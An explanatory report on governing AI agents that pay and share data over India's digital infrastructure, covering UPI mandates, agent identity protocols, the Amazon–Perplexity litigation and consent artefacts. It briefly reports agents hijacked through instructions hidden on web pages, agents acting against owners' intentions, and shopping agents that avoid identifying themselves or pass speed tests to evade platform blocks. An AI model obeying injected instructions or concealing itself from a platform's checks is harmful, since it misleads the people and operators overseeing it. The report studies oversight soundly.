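# Overseeing AI agents through shared digital infrastructure or through certification

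## Shared digital rails, AI agents and two ways to oversee them

A digital rail is a shared system through which many organisations send payments, data or orders under common technical rules. Competing banks, for example, can move money over the same rail. The designers of today's payment rails mostly assumed that a person would read a screen and approve each payment. That assumption does not hold for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a person or an organisation without approval of each step. Some agents have begun to pay, share data and trade over rails that predate them.

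There are two broad ways to constrain an agent from outside. The body that runs the rail can build limits into it, so that a payment or data request that breaks a rule fails, or an independent assessor can examine the agent and state whether it meets some standard. India has built public rails on a larger scale than almost any other country, and both approaches are already in early use there.

### India's rails and who runs them

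Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of rails for identity, payments and data exchange that are open to many users and run or governed in the public interest. Definitions vary a little. Sankritik and Shetty, in *Digital Public Infrastructure*, a background paper for the World Bank, stress public-interest principles and a legal framework. Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, place DPI in its own layer, above the cables and data centres and below the services people use.

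Three Indian systems show what such rails do. Aadhaar, the identity rail, gives each person a number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, and banks and telephone companies can use it to verify customers' identities. Sankritik and Shetty count 1.419 billion Aadhaar numbers by May 2025 and more than 2.84 billion identity checks in January of that year. The Account Aggregator framework carries data. It lets a person send bank, insurance or tax records to a recipient such as a lender through a licensed intermediary, which needs the person's consent. In March 2025, 17 of these intermediaries connected 112 institutions that held data with 410 that wanted it.

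The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts, and the payer needs only a phone number, a payment address or a QR code. In November 2026 it handled 24.72 billion payments, about 824 million a day, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of India's payments by number in the first half of the year but only 9.6 per cent by value, so it mainly carries small payments. The daily figure works out at more than 9,500 payments a second. Nobody reviews payments one by one at that rate, so any checks a rail applies to each payment have to be automatic and fast.

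A rail operator runs a rail and sets its technical rules. The banks, apps and service providers connected to the rail are its participants. UPI's operator is the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). According to its *Guide to On-boarding and Off-boarding*, NPCI is a non-profit company that grew out of an initiative of the Reserve Bank of India (the central bank) and the Indian Banks' Association. NPCI decides which banks and apps may join UPI, sets their duties and liabilities, and routes the payments between them. An app such as PhonePe or Google Pay joins through a sponsoring bank.

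NPCI has a good deal of power for a company. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, point out that it sets the terms of the UPI network and promotes its own payment app there, although no law classifies it as a regulator. No Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or attaches safeguards to it either. Governing agents through UPI would in effect give NPCI more regulatory work.

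### An agent that buys groceries

An agent here means software that chooses what to do and does it without fresh approval. A chatbot that suggests a shopping list is not an agent, but it becomes one when it buys the items itself. A standing order for the electricity bill also acts without fresh approval, but it is not an agent because its owner has already decided whom it pays and when.

*When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) gives the example of a household that tells its agent to keep the usual groceries in stock for at most Rs 2,000 a week. The agent works out what is running low, compares what the shops offer, places an order and pays over UPI, without anyone approving the individual purchases.

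The case is only slightly ahead of current practice. NPCI has been developing a protocol to admit agents to UPI. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the protocol was waiting for the Reserve Bank's clearance. The payments company Pine Labs has launched a private scheme in which the customer authorises once and the agent then pays by itself. Its first live use was buying digital gold at a target price, according to ANI's *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026).

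Seth also lists ways the grocery agent might disappoint the family. It might buy a cheaper product than the one they like, interpret "usual groceries" differently than they do, or let an online platform steer it to something more expensive. All of these can happen in a week when the agent spends Rs 1,900 and stays within its limit. It is much easier to check whether the agent kept to the limit than whether it did the task as the family wanted.

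### What each approach examines, and when

Infrastructure-level oversight consists of rules that the rail applies to every action passing through it. Each check examines a specific action, such as a payment of a certain amount from one account to a particular shop. It happens when someone submits the action and can stop it before any money moves. The rail operator and the participants share this work, since the operator's rules require a payer's bank, for example, to carry out some of the checks. The checks don't assess the quality of the agent, so a careless agent and a careful one that submit the same request under the same authority get the same answer. This is useful when nobody knows how careful the agent is, but it also means that a foolish request can pass if it breaks no rule.

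The idea that technical design can govern people goes back to the early years of the commercial Internet. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that technological capabilities and design choices impose rules on a network's users, as law does, and that policymakers should recognise these rules and encourage their use. Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). According to Grimmelmann (2005), who calls Reidenberg's article the most important precursor, Lessig argued that choices about the Internet's technical future are questions of social policy, because they will have the force of law while defying many of our assumptions about law. UPI's PIN check is an example. Under a statute against unauthorised payments, the police and the courts have to deal with people who make them. The PIN check makes a payment with the wrong PIN fail, so no official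 has to enforce the rule, and none can waive it in a deserving case. Indian policymakers now use the term techno-legal regulation for deliberately building legal requirements into technical systems.

External assurance, by contrast, examines the system itself. Someone other than the system's maker or user carries out the examination and issues a report, an opinion or a certificate. Certification is the form of assurance that ends in a formal statement that the system meets a stated standard. An assessor of the grocery agent would look at how its maker built it and how it behaves. For example, the assessor could run it through a thousand simulated weeks and count the weeks in which it overspent or bought things nobody had asked for. An assessment cannot stop a particular payment, and it can stop a deployment only where a law, a customer or a rail operator requires the certificate. Otherwise,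 it only provides information, and its effect depends on who reads it.

Certification happens after a system is built but often before it is deployed, and so before it has had a chance to do harm. The description of certification as oversight "after the fact", which people sometimes use, is therefore only partly right. An assessor may also repeat the examination every year or after each major change. The timing is a matter of policy. India's data protection act of 2023, as Rajkotwala and Jadhav explain, requires no impact assessment or independent audit before deployment from most firms that handle personal data, while firms that the government has separately designated must have both every year. The real gap in oversight is between examinations. If the maker of the grocery agent replaces the underlying model during that time, the certificate still describes the earlier version.

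Infrastructure-level oversight can also happen after the fact. A rail can keep an audit log, which doesn't stop anything at the time but records events so that others can later check what happened.

UPI already combines the two approaches for ordinary payment apps. NPCI's rules make the sponsoring bank responsible for ensuring that an app and its systems are audited, and NPCI can also audit participants itself or through a third party. According to NPCI, the app audits that banks must arrange cover security and the integrity of customers' data. That scope is sensible for an app that passes on a customer's decisions, but it would leave out most of what one would want to know about software that makes the decisions.

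Legal liability and safety training also constrain agents and are easy to confuse with these approaches. Legal liability determines who bears a loss, and the prospect of having to pay influences makers and users beforehand. Developers use safety training to make the model itself less disposed to act harmfully. Suppose the grocery agent is about to spend Rs 5,000 on a festival hamper. If safety training has worked, the agent drops the idea. If it has failed, a value cap on the rail (a ceiling on the money moved per transaction or per period) can still block the payment. The household could have learned beforehand from a certificate how the agent responded when an assessor tempted it to make such purchases. If the agent buys the hamper anyway, liability law determines whether the household, the shop, the bank or the agent's maker bears the Rs 5,000 loss.

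### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

An assessor's first opportunity comes before the household chooses an agent. A certificate can do the most good at this point because the household can still pick a different product.

Next, the household tells the agent in ordinary language to buy groceries for at most Rs 2,000 a week. None of this instruction reaches UPI, but a mandate can. A mandate is a recorded grant of authority to the agent, with its limits and expiry. UPI already has messages for creating, changing and revoking mandates on a customer's account, which Oracle's *India Unified Payments Interface-UPI* documents for banks that connect to the system. The household approves the mandate once, and this is the first point at which the rail can intervene, by rejecting a mandate that exceeds what the rules allow.

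Turning the instruction into a mandate is harder than it sounds. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic AI payments on UPI*, reports that the planned protocol would build partly on Reserve Pay, a UPI feature that lets a customer block a sum of money for several later debits. Banks currently limit such a block to about $105, or roughly Rs 10,000, for up to 90 days. That sum is five weeks' budget for this household. If payments were checked only against the block, the agent could spend all of it in the first week. The rail can enforce the weekly ceiling only if somebody has written it into the mandate.

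The agent then decides that rice, oil and milk are low, compares sellers and chooses a basket for Rs 640. Every failure on Seth's list would occur at this step, in which a payment rail plays no part. A rail for orders might play one. India's Open Network for Digital Commerce carries catalogues and orders between buying and selling apps, so a rule about what an agent may buy could in principle operate there. An assessor can study this kind of choice in advance, on test cases that resemble the household's kitchen more or less closely, but neither approach controls the agent while it is choosing.

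The agent then asks to pay, which starts the rail's main checks. In an ordinary UPI payment, as Setu's *UPI 102* describes it, the app collects and encrypts the payer's PIN and computes a fingerprint of the phone. The app company's server compares the fingerprint with the one on file and forwards the request through a bank to NPCI. These steps link the payment to a person and a device. With an agent, that link is weaker because the person may have given approval weeks ago and the agent may be running on a server rather than on the phone.

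NPCI looks up the shop's payment address to find the account behind it. It then passes the authorisation to the household's bank, which in an ordinary payment verifies the PIN and debits the account. NPCI then asks the shop's bank to credit the money and notifies the apps on both sides. *Understanding UPI (Part 2)* gives the steps in this order. For a payment under a mandate, the check before the debit would have to establish that the mandate is still in force and that it covers Rs 640. This check is the last point at which a refusal would cause the household nothing worse than a late delivery.

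The hardest question for the rail is how to tell a payment the customer authorised from one that an agent makes with the customer's genuine credentials but against the customer's intention. In a December 2026 speech, Swaminathan J., a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, asked how a bank's monitoring can do this, according to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). The amount won't reveal the difference, because a mistaken grocery order for Rs 640 looks just like a correct one. The average UPI payment in November 2026 was Rs 1,259, according to Free Press Journal's *UPI Hits Record 824 Million Daily Transactions In November* (2026).

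The shop now has its money, but the banks still have to settle with each other. Under NPCI's *UPI Settlement Process*, NPCI adds up what each bank owes and is owed, then debits or credits the difference to the bank's account at the Reserve Bank. The Rs 640 is merged into that total, and it is too late to stop the agent. If the household objects to the purchase, it has to use the dispute procedure, for which the banks must keep records of the transaction.

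Those records also give an assessor a second chance to check the agent, at the next periodic audit or after a run of complaints. They would show the amount, the time and the parties, but to judge whether the agent did what the household wanted, the assessor would also need the original instruction and the contents of the basket, neither of which was needed to make the payment.

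## Establishing which agent is acting, and for whom

NPCI might want to give AI agents a lower spending limit than people, keep fuller records of what they buy, or suspend a faulty agent across UPI. It can't do any of this unless it can tell that a request came from an agent, and UPI's PIN and phone checks don't show that. If the household in the grocery example gives its agent the PIN and lets it run on the phone, the payment for rice and oil looks like the household's own, and no rule for agents will apply to it.

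Limits that cover every payment from an account would still work if no one could tell who or what made each payment. Recognizing agents matters for rules that treat them differently from people, or that treat one agent differently from another.

### Four things to establish

An operator of shared digital infrastructure needs to know which agent is acting, who answers for it, what it has permission to do, and whether anyone has since withdrawn that permission. People tend to use "identity" loosely for all four, but it is possible to know one without knowing the others. For example, a shop may know exactly which agent placed an order without knowing whether anyone authorised it to buy.

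Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving each agent an ID with at least a unique identifier, much as aircraft have tail numbers. The ID would belong to an instance, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user, with its own memory, tools and history. Suppose 100,000 households use the same grocery agent and a malicious web page hijacks one household's copy. An operator that knew only the product's name would have to block all 100,000 copies or none, but with an ID for each instance, it could block only the hijacked copy. If the product itself were faulty, the operator would need to find every copy, so a useful ID would also record the maker and version.

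An agent can start other agents to do parts of its work, and an ID could link these agents to the one that created them. Chan and colleagues point out that the access tokens websites now issue to software can't do this, because each token works for only one service.

Nobody can fine an agent or take it to court, so a person or company has to answer for it. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a number plate, which lets the police trace a car through the registry without revealing the driver to passers-by. Similarly, a shop needn't learn the name of the household whose agent it deals with. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

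Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a fraud against Spotify in which one person generated songs by computer and streamed them from multiple fake accounts to collect millions of dollars in royalties. But binding requires someone to collect personal information, which can leak, and the loss of anonymity may deter whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues therefore don't want it for every use of agents. These objections are weaker for payments, since banks already have to know who their customers are.

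The responsible person isn't always obvious. If an office agent orders the wrong parts, the employee who used it, the manager who reviewed its work and the company could each bear some of the blame. Binding gives an investigator somebody to start with, but it doesn't divide the responsibility among them.

The mandate should name the agent as well as the customer, because otherwise any software that got hold of the mandate could spend under it. A record of consent to data sharing likewise has to name the recipient.

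Permission is harder to withdraw than to grant. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A signed mandate can therefore prove that the household granted the authority, but the signature remains valid after the household changes its mind. Either whoever checks the mandate has to consult a current list of cancelled mandates before each payment, or mandates have to expire so quickly that cancellation hardly matters. Cancellations are easier to check in UPI because every payment passes through NPCI and the household's bank, and either could look up the mandate's status as it does. A shop that checks signatures by itself depends on someone else to publish the list.

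A household can revoke the mandate it gave an agent, but only a body that keeps a register of agents can suspend every copy of a faulty product at once.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted its authority had the right to do so. They propose a register that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person and allows the agent's authority to be ended.

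Their complaint fits agents that deal with each other across company boundaries better than it fits UPI. Chan and colleagues note that where a service has already verified its users, as banks do, an agent's actions are attributable to the user by default. But the bank may not find out which agent the customer used or who made it.

### The planned protocol for UPI

Press reports call NPCI's planned protocol both the Unified Agent Protocol and the Unified Agentic Protocol (UAP). Business Standard describes it as a common framework for registering, verifying and authorising agents that would leave the underlying payment system unchanged. Registration would presumably give NPCI or its participants a list of known agents. Verification would check that the agent behind a request is on that list, and authorisation would check that the customer has allowed it to pay.

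The protocol would build on two existing UPI features, UPI Circle and Reserve Pay. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to a secondary user, such as a family member, and Apetrei reports that this user could be an AI agent. Reserve Pay currently has a ceiling and a 90-day limit on blocked funds, both of which may change for agents.

For the grocery agent, UPI Circle would record that it spends on behalf of this household, and Reserve Pay would set the money aside. These features already provide a good part of the binding and the mandate, but they lack a way to identify the agent itself, which registration could provide. A relative who pays through UPI Circle has a phone and can enter a PIN or use a fingerprint, but an agent on a company's server has no fingerprint and may have no phone.

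According to Apetrei, who draws on Reuters, merchants would connect directly to NPCI's system, and customers would set rules for when an agent may pay and how much. The system would also include identity verification and audit trails. NPCI also plans a liability framework, but the sources gave no details of it. This omission is significant because a register of agents and owners is of limited use to a defrauded customer if nobody knows which registered party has to pay.

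All of this comes from unnamed sources. Kanchwala's *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* reports that NPCI had not formally confirmed the framework as of early September 2026. The design may well change before anyone uses it. The reports also leave open who would issue an agent's identity, which part of a request the agent would sign, and whether NPCI or the customer's bank would check it.

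NPCI had planned to launch the protocol on 10 September 2026 at the Global Fintech Fest, an industry conference in Mumbai, but late the evening before, the payments industry learned that the launch would not go ahead. The concerns were user protection, the liabilities that might arise if agents "go rogue", and governance standards for a new technology. Two of the five people who spoke to Business Standard expected NPCI to work through these over the next few months before seeking the Reserve Bank's clearance again. One of the five said that existing rules assume human users, so the industry needs enforceable guidelines for agents that start and authorise payments.

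These reasons mostly concern what happens when a recognised agent with a valid mandate does something its owner didn't want, rather than whether software can recognise the agent. The Reserve Bank's deputy governor was still raising this problem in December. NPCI is also developing a similar protocol for RuPay, India's domestic card network.

### Who vouches for an agent in the private protocols

Private companies have moved faster. Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reports that by September 2026 leading payment companies had launched frameworks for agents in the United States, Europe, Singapore and Australia. The main designs differ in who vouches for the agent, what is signed and who checks the signature.

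Visa designed its Trusted Agent Protocol mainly for shops. Rishi Chhabra, Visa's country manager for India, said in October 2026 that it helps shops verify an agent's identity and determine what the agent may do (Business Standard, *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*, 2026). In the version Visa published in 2025, Visa approves the agent, which then signs its requests to the shop's website with its own secret key. The shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory that Visa keeps. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

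Mastercard's Agent Pay, also announced in 2025, relies more on the card network. Mastercard registers the agent and issues a token that replaces the customer's card number and is tied to that agent. Mastercard and the customer's bank can then tell that an agent is paying, even if the shop doesn't check.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the customer's instruction. In its first version, from September 2025, the customer signs a mandate. If the customer will be absent when the agent buys, the mandate sets conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The shop and the payment companies can later compare the purchase with the mandate, which helps in a dispute because the mandate preserves some of the instruction that an ordinary payment record leaves out. The first version did less to establish which agents deserved trust, and largely left that to lists of approved parties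 that participants would keep themselves.

Pine Labs' P3P is the closest of these to the UPI plan because it already runs on UPI. After the customer approves once, the agent pays under UPI's arrangements for one-time mandates and for several debits from one block of funds. According to ANI, a separate service called Grantex provides the agent's identity, delegated authorisation, spending controls and audit record. It seems, then, that the bank can refuse a debit that exceeds the blocked sum, while finer conditions depend on Grantex. Pine Labs says that Grantex keeps the AI "within its bounds", but this is a vendor's description of its own product at launch, when only one platform was using it.

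A shop can ignore Visa's signature and still sell to an unapproved agent. As Chan and colleagues observe, an agent ID is useful only if the other side recognises it. NPCI could make its check compulsory because every UPI payment goes through NPCI. This would be a national rail's main advantage over the private schemes, but it applies only to payments where the agent identifies itself as an agent.

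A valid signature shows only that someone used the agent's key. A thief who copies the key can pass as the agent until somebody revokes it, and a hijacked agent's requests still carry valid signatures.

Several such schemes will probably coexist for some time. Nirav Kamdar, the chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, told the same October conference that the industry shouldn't assume a single protocol would dominate. An agent might hold a Visa identity, a Mastercard token and a UPI registration at once. If NPCI suspended the agent for overspending, it could still pay by card unless the operators had agreed to tell each other about suspensions.

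### Private builders and public identity

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that private firms can build most of these systems and that governments should mainly help to verify identity. Chan reasons that developers have an incentive to offer specific, limited permissions that customers can revoke, because customers prefer agents they can control. Websites want to block spam and malicious agents but admit agents that buy things, so they have an incentive to build ways to tell them apart. Standards bodies that already maintain internet protocols can make the resulting systems compatible.

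The incentive is weaker for dangers that no single customer pays to avoid. Chan gives the example of several businesses that use the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker could hijack the agent at every one of these businesses by hiding one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. Chan sees a stronger case for government involvement here, but thinks governments should do little more than monitor the risk for now.

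According to Chan, the only gap that clearly requires the state is verifying government IDs. If a business wants its agent to present a government ID to a supplier, the government has to provide a way to check that the ID is genuine, such as a published public key. This is cheap where a digital identity system already exists, as with Aadhaar in India.

NPCI falls between the two sides of this division, since it is a company but can't launch its protocol without the central bank's consent. It also risks less than most companies if customers dislike its product, because they can't easily move their UPI payments to a competitor. Chan's argument from incentives therefore gives little reassurance about NPCI. Events in 2026 do support Chan on speed, since Pine Labs had a scheme running on UPI in June, while the national protocol missed its launch date in September. Whether the central bank's caution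 was worth the delay depends on how often agents misuse their mandates, and there has been too little use in India to tell.

Chan also acknowledges that private builders may put their own interests first. They might set default spending limits too high, lock customers in, or favour some agents over others, especially if they make agents of their own. When Chan wrote, it wasn't yet clear whether builders would favour some agents, and Chan recommended that governments watch for it. The incentive to identify agents also depends on how websites respond, because an agent's maker gains if websites admit identified agents, but not if websites use the information to block those agents.

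### Agents that pass for their owners

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, arose from this conflict. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own device then sends the requests to Amazon, so Amazon receives them from a customer's browser, much as it would if the customer were clicking.

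Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not permit Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. A user-agent string is a line of text that a browser sends to identify its software. The string is unsigned and can be falsified, so even a rule requiring one would identify only agents whose makers were willing to comply.

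Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a shop may have good security reasons to recognise agents and a commercial reason to exclude them.

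On 9 March 2026 a federal district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order a week later and set it aside on 4 August. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that this means a person. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the agent was a tool, "however advanced", and Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's.

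The court thus decided that the agent was acting for the user, at least under this statute. It did not require the agent to identify itself, so in effect binding the agent to a user was enough. A shop that wants to apply different rules to agents can't use the anti-hacking law to find out which visitors are agents, so long as the agents work through the user's browser as Comet does.

The decision is narrow. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray point out that the result might be different for an agent whose maker's servers contacted the shop directly. In a footnote, the court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract. On 10 September the court refused another request from Amazon to bar Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

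The case has since gone back to the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on technical facts about which computers communicated with which, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon can prove it.

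Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says users place their passwords in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. Muse users began to see a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits without Muse's cooperation.

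Detection of this kind may not keep working. Chan and colleagues discuss puzzles meant to tell humans from software, which they regard as unreliable, and tests of whether a visitor acts faster than a person could. Such methods work only while agents behave differently from people, and an agent can slow down to pass a speed test. A website that makes its tests stricter will also turn away more human customers.

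Chan and colleagues describe an alternative called an agent channel, a separate entrance for agents with its own rules. Agents would have a reason to use it if it were faster or simpler than the pages made for people. In 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that the time to introduce such channels might be short, since agents would soon be able to use human interfaces well enough without them. Comet and Muse suggest that agents can already do this for shopping.

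NPCI can offer agents a better incentive to identify themselves than most websites can. A registered agent could pay without asking the household for a PIN each time, while an unregistered one would need the PIN for every ordinary payment. Most households would probably rather register the agent than give it the PIN to their bank account. But the stricter NPCI makes the rules for registered agents, the more agents it should expect to pay under their owners' names. If a registered agent may spend only small sums, for example, a family that wants its agent to book a Rs 30,000 flight has a reason to give it the PIN and let it pay as a person. NPCI would then have neither the agent's ID nor its mandate for one of the largest payments the agent makes.

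## Consent managers: permission recorded and checked by the infrastructure

An agent that compares loans or keeps a budget for a household needs the household's bank records as well as permission to pay. India already has infrastructure that records permission to share such data in a file that software can check. A consent manager is an intermediary through which a person gives, reviews and withdraws consent to data sharing. In India's Account Aggregator framework, licensed intermediaries do this for financial data. They have operated publicly since September 2021, so they have a track record to examine.

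### One loan application

Suppose the household wants a loan for a refrigerator, and the lender wants to see six months of bank transactions. The customer first registers with an aggregator and links the bank account to it. Sahamati, the industry body that the Reserve Bank recognises as the aggregators' self-regulatory organisation, describes the next steps in its *Consent Workflow*. The lender sends the aggregator a request that specifies the data, purpose and duration. The aggregator shows the request to the customer in its app or on its website, and the customer approves or refuses it.

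If the customer approves, the aggregator creates a consent artefact, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what data may be shared, with whom, for what purpose and for how long. It sends copies to the lender and the bank before any financial data are shared.

The lender must then request the data separately, as Sahamati's *FI Request Workflow* describes. The aggregator checks the request against the artefact and forwards it to the bank, which does its own check. The Reserve Bank of India's (2025) directions for aggregators require the bank to verify that the consent is valid, that the dates and usage match, and that the aggregator is genuine. The bank then signs the records, so that the lender can detect any alteration, and encrypts them. The aggregator collects the file and delivers it to the lender.

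The aggregator can't read the data it carries. As Setu explains in its developer guide, the lender and the bank create new keys for every fetch and use them to agree on a secret. Both start from the same public point G on a mathematical curve. The lender picks a secret number a and sends aG, and the bank picks b and sends bG. Each multiplies what it receives by its own number, so both get abG and derive the key to the file from it. The aggregator sees only aG and bG, and the scheme relies on it being hard to work out a or b from these.

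The directions also forbid aggregators from asking for customers' bank passwords or PINs and from keeping customers' financial information. A break-in at an aggregator might therefore reveal who had shared data with whom, but it shouldn't expose bank statements.

### What the rail enforces and what it only records

Sahamati's *Consent Artefact* gives a sample artefact for a loan application. The table lists the artefact's fields and who can check each one, either when the lender asks for data or afterwards.

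| Field | Value in the sample | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The customer's identifier at the aggregator | The aggregator |
| Source of the data | One bank | The aggregator, which sends the request only there |
| Recipient | One lender | The aggregator, before it delivers the file |
| Kinds of data | Profile, account summary and transactions | The aggregator and the bank |
| Period the records cover | 1 June to 1 December 2019 | The aggregator and the bank |
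| Start and expiry of the consent | 6 to 26 December 2019 | The aggregator and the bank |
| Number of fetches | One | The aggregator and the bank |
| Signature | The aggregator's | The bank |
| Purpose | To process a loan application | Nobody on the rail, once the lender has the data |
| Storage | The lender may keep a copy | Nobody on the rail |
| Data life (how long the lender may use the data) | 15 days | Nobody on the rail |

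The request fails if the lender asks for records from 2018 or asks again in January 2020. But the rail can't stop the lender from keeping the file for a year or using it to decide whom to sell insurance to, because the lender has already decrypted the data on its own computers. The lender could also pass the data to another company, so the rail controls only who receives it first.

Sahamati's technical guide makes the same division between a "consent boundary", which the system checks on each request, and a "purpose boundary", which limits what the recipient may do with the data. The Reserve Bank of India's directions forbid any use or disclosure that the artefact doesn't allow, but someone has to discover a breach before anyone can punish it. The directions require an external audit of each aggregator's systems at least once every two years. That audit wouldn't find a file that a lender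 should have deleted, because an assessor would have to examine the lender's own databases to find it.

The stated purpose partly determines which requests aggregators accept. Sahamati's members have agreed on upper limits for common purposes, and since 1 June 2025 aggregators have rejected requests that exceed them, according to Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library*. For a loan application, the limits in Sahamati's *Fair Use in the AA Ecosystem* (2024) were one fetch, 14 months of records, one month for the consent, and one month for keeping the data. A consent to monitor a borrower's account can last as long as the loan, up to five years, and a consent for collecting overdue payments can last up to eight years.

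These limits work only if the lender states its purpose honestly. Under the Sahamati FAQs, lenders may not obtain consent for "personal finance management" when the customer has come for a loan. An aggregator would struggle to catch a lender that did this, since it doesn't see the lender's dealings with the customer. It can reject a request for a data life of two months, but it can't tell whether a lender that promised one month deletes the data on time.

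One approval can allow many fetches. A sample consent from Sahamati for monitoring a borrower's account runs for two years and allows five fetches a month, or 120 in all. The customer can revoke such a consent, in whole or in part, and the aggregator must then send the bank a new artefact. Revocation stops later fetches but doesn't remove the copies the lender already has.

### Cookie banners, login permissions and the new consent managers

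An aggregator is a separate company with duties to the customer, and the bank won't release data without a valid artefact, so a lender can't get the data by ignoring a refusal. Cookie banners, which may have led people to expect little from consent, lack this check. The website that wants the data hires a company to collect visitors' choices, then has to act on those choices itself.

Login permissions are closer to consent managers. Many websites let a user grant an app access to, say, a calendar without sharing a password, usually through a standard called OAuth. Once the user approves, the calendar service issues the app a token, which the app presents each time it requests data. This also puts a real check between the app and the data. But each service issues its own tokens and keeps its own list of them, and a basic OAuth token needn't include the purpose of the access or a deadline for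 deleting the data. The consent artefact, by contrast, has a standard format across banks, and a customer can review the consents given through an aggregator in one place.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 extends the idea beyond finance by creating a class of registered consent managers for all kinds of personal data. Registration opened on schedule on 13 November 2026, and the government launched a portal for applications, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least Rs 20 million. The Data Protection Board of India must assess the applications, but as of 14 November the government had not finished appointing the board's chairperson and members, so nobody could yet decide on them, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

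The provisions that let a person deal with companies through a consent manager take effect only in May 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*).

The new consent managers may be weaker than the aggregators. A prize-winning student essay on the legal site SCC Online notes that aggregators have exact technical specifications for consent records and data transfer, while the data protection rules require only an "interoperable" platform of consent managers. According to the essay, consent managers will mainly keep records of consent, for at least seven years, rather than carry data. If a hospital or a shop has no standard way to check consent before it releases data, a consent manager can record a refusal but can't block the transfer. The essay adds that it is unclear whether existing aggregators must also register with the Board, or which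 regulator would act first if one of them broke the rules.

A consent manager's interests may also differ from its users'. Jain's *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent* reports policymakers' argument that consent managers will protect users because they earn a small fee for each exchange and have no need to exploit the data. Under a pricing model that began on 1 December 2026, lenders and other data users pay the aggregators, who pass on part of the money to the banks and to Sahamati, while customers pay nothing. An aggregator that can't read the data has little opportunity to exploit it, but it presumably earns more when customers agree to share it.

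### The record so far

By 30 October 2026, customers had given 620 million consents and the network had shared data more than 7 billion times, according to IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026). That is about 11 times per consent. Sixteen aggregators connected 177 institutions holding data to 1,212 seeking it.

The number of people using the system is less certain. Mint's *Consent-driven credit*, by an executive of the credit bureau CRIF, estimates it at 80 to 90 million, or about 8 per cent of Indian adults. The article counts 272 million linked accounts, an average of about three per user. Some reports count each linked account as a user, which roughly triples the figure.

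These totals show that the system works at scale, though less reliably than UPI. Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined*, which covers lending between April and September 2025, reports that lenders obtained the data in 65 to 70 per cent of attempts, up from 35 to 40 per cent earlier.

CGAP, a partnership based at the World Bank that works on access to finance, surveyed Indian smartphone users in late 2023 and again between September and November 2024. The second survey, with Sahamati as partner, covered 1,860 people, all interviewed in person (CGAP 2025). Among those who hadn't used an aggregator for a loan, 30 per cent recognised the service when the interviewer described it, up from 12 per cent a year earlier. 35 per cent of men knew of it, compared with 25 per cent of women, and the gap had grown from three points to ten. Only 18 per cent of people without upper secondary education knew of it,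 compared with 35 per cent of those with it.

CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports that a fifth of respondents had applied for a loan in the previous 18 months. Of these, 21 per cent recalled sharing data through an aggregator, up from 10 per cent in 2023. Some 85 per cent of those who had shared data this way called the experience good or very good, but that is about 80 people at most. The share of respondents who would at least consider doing so for a better loan offer rose from 33 to 71 per cent.

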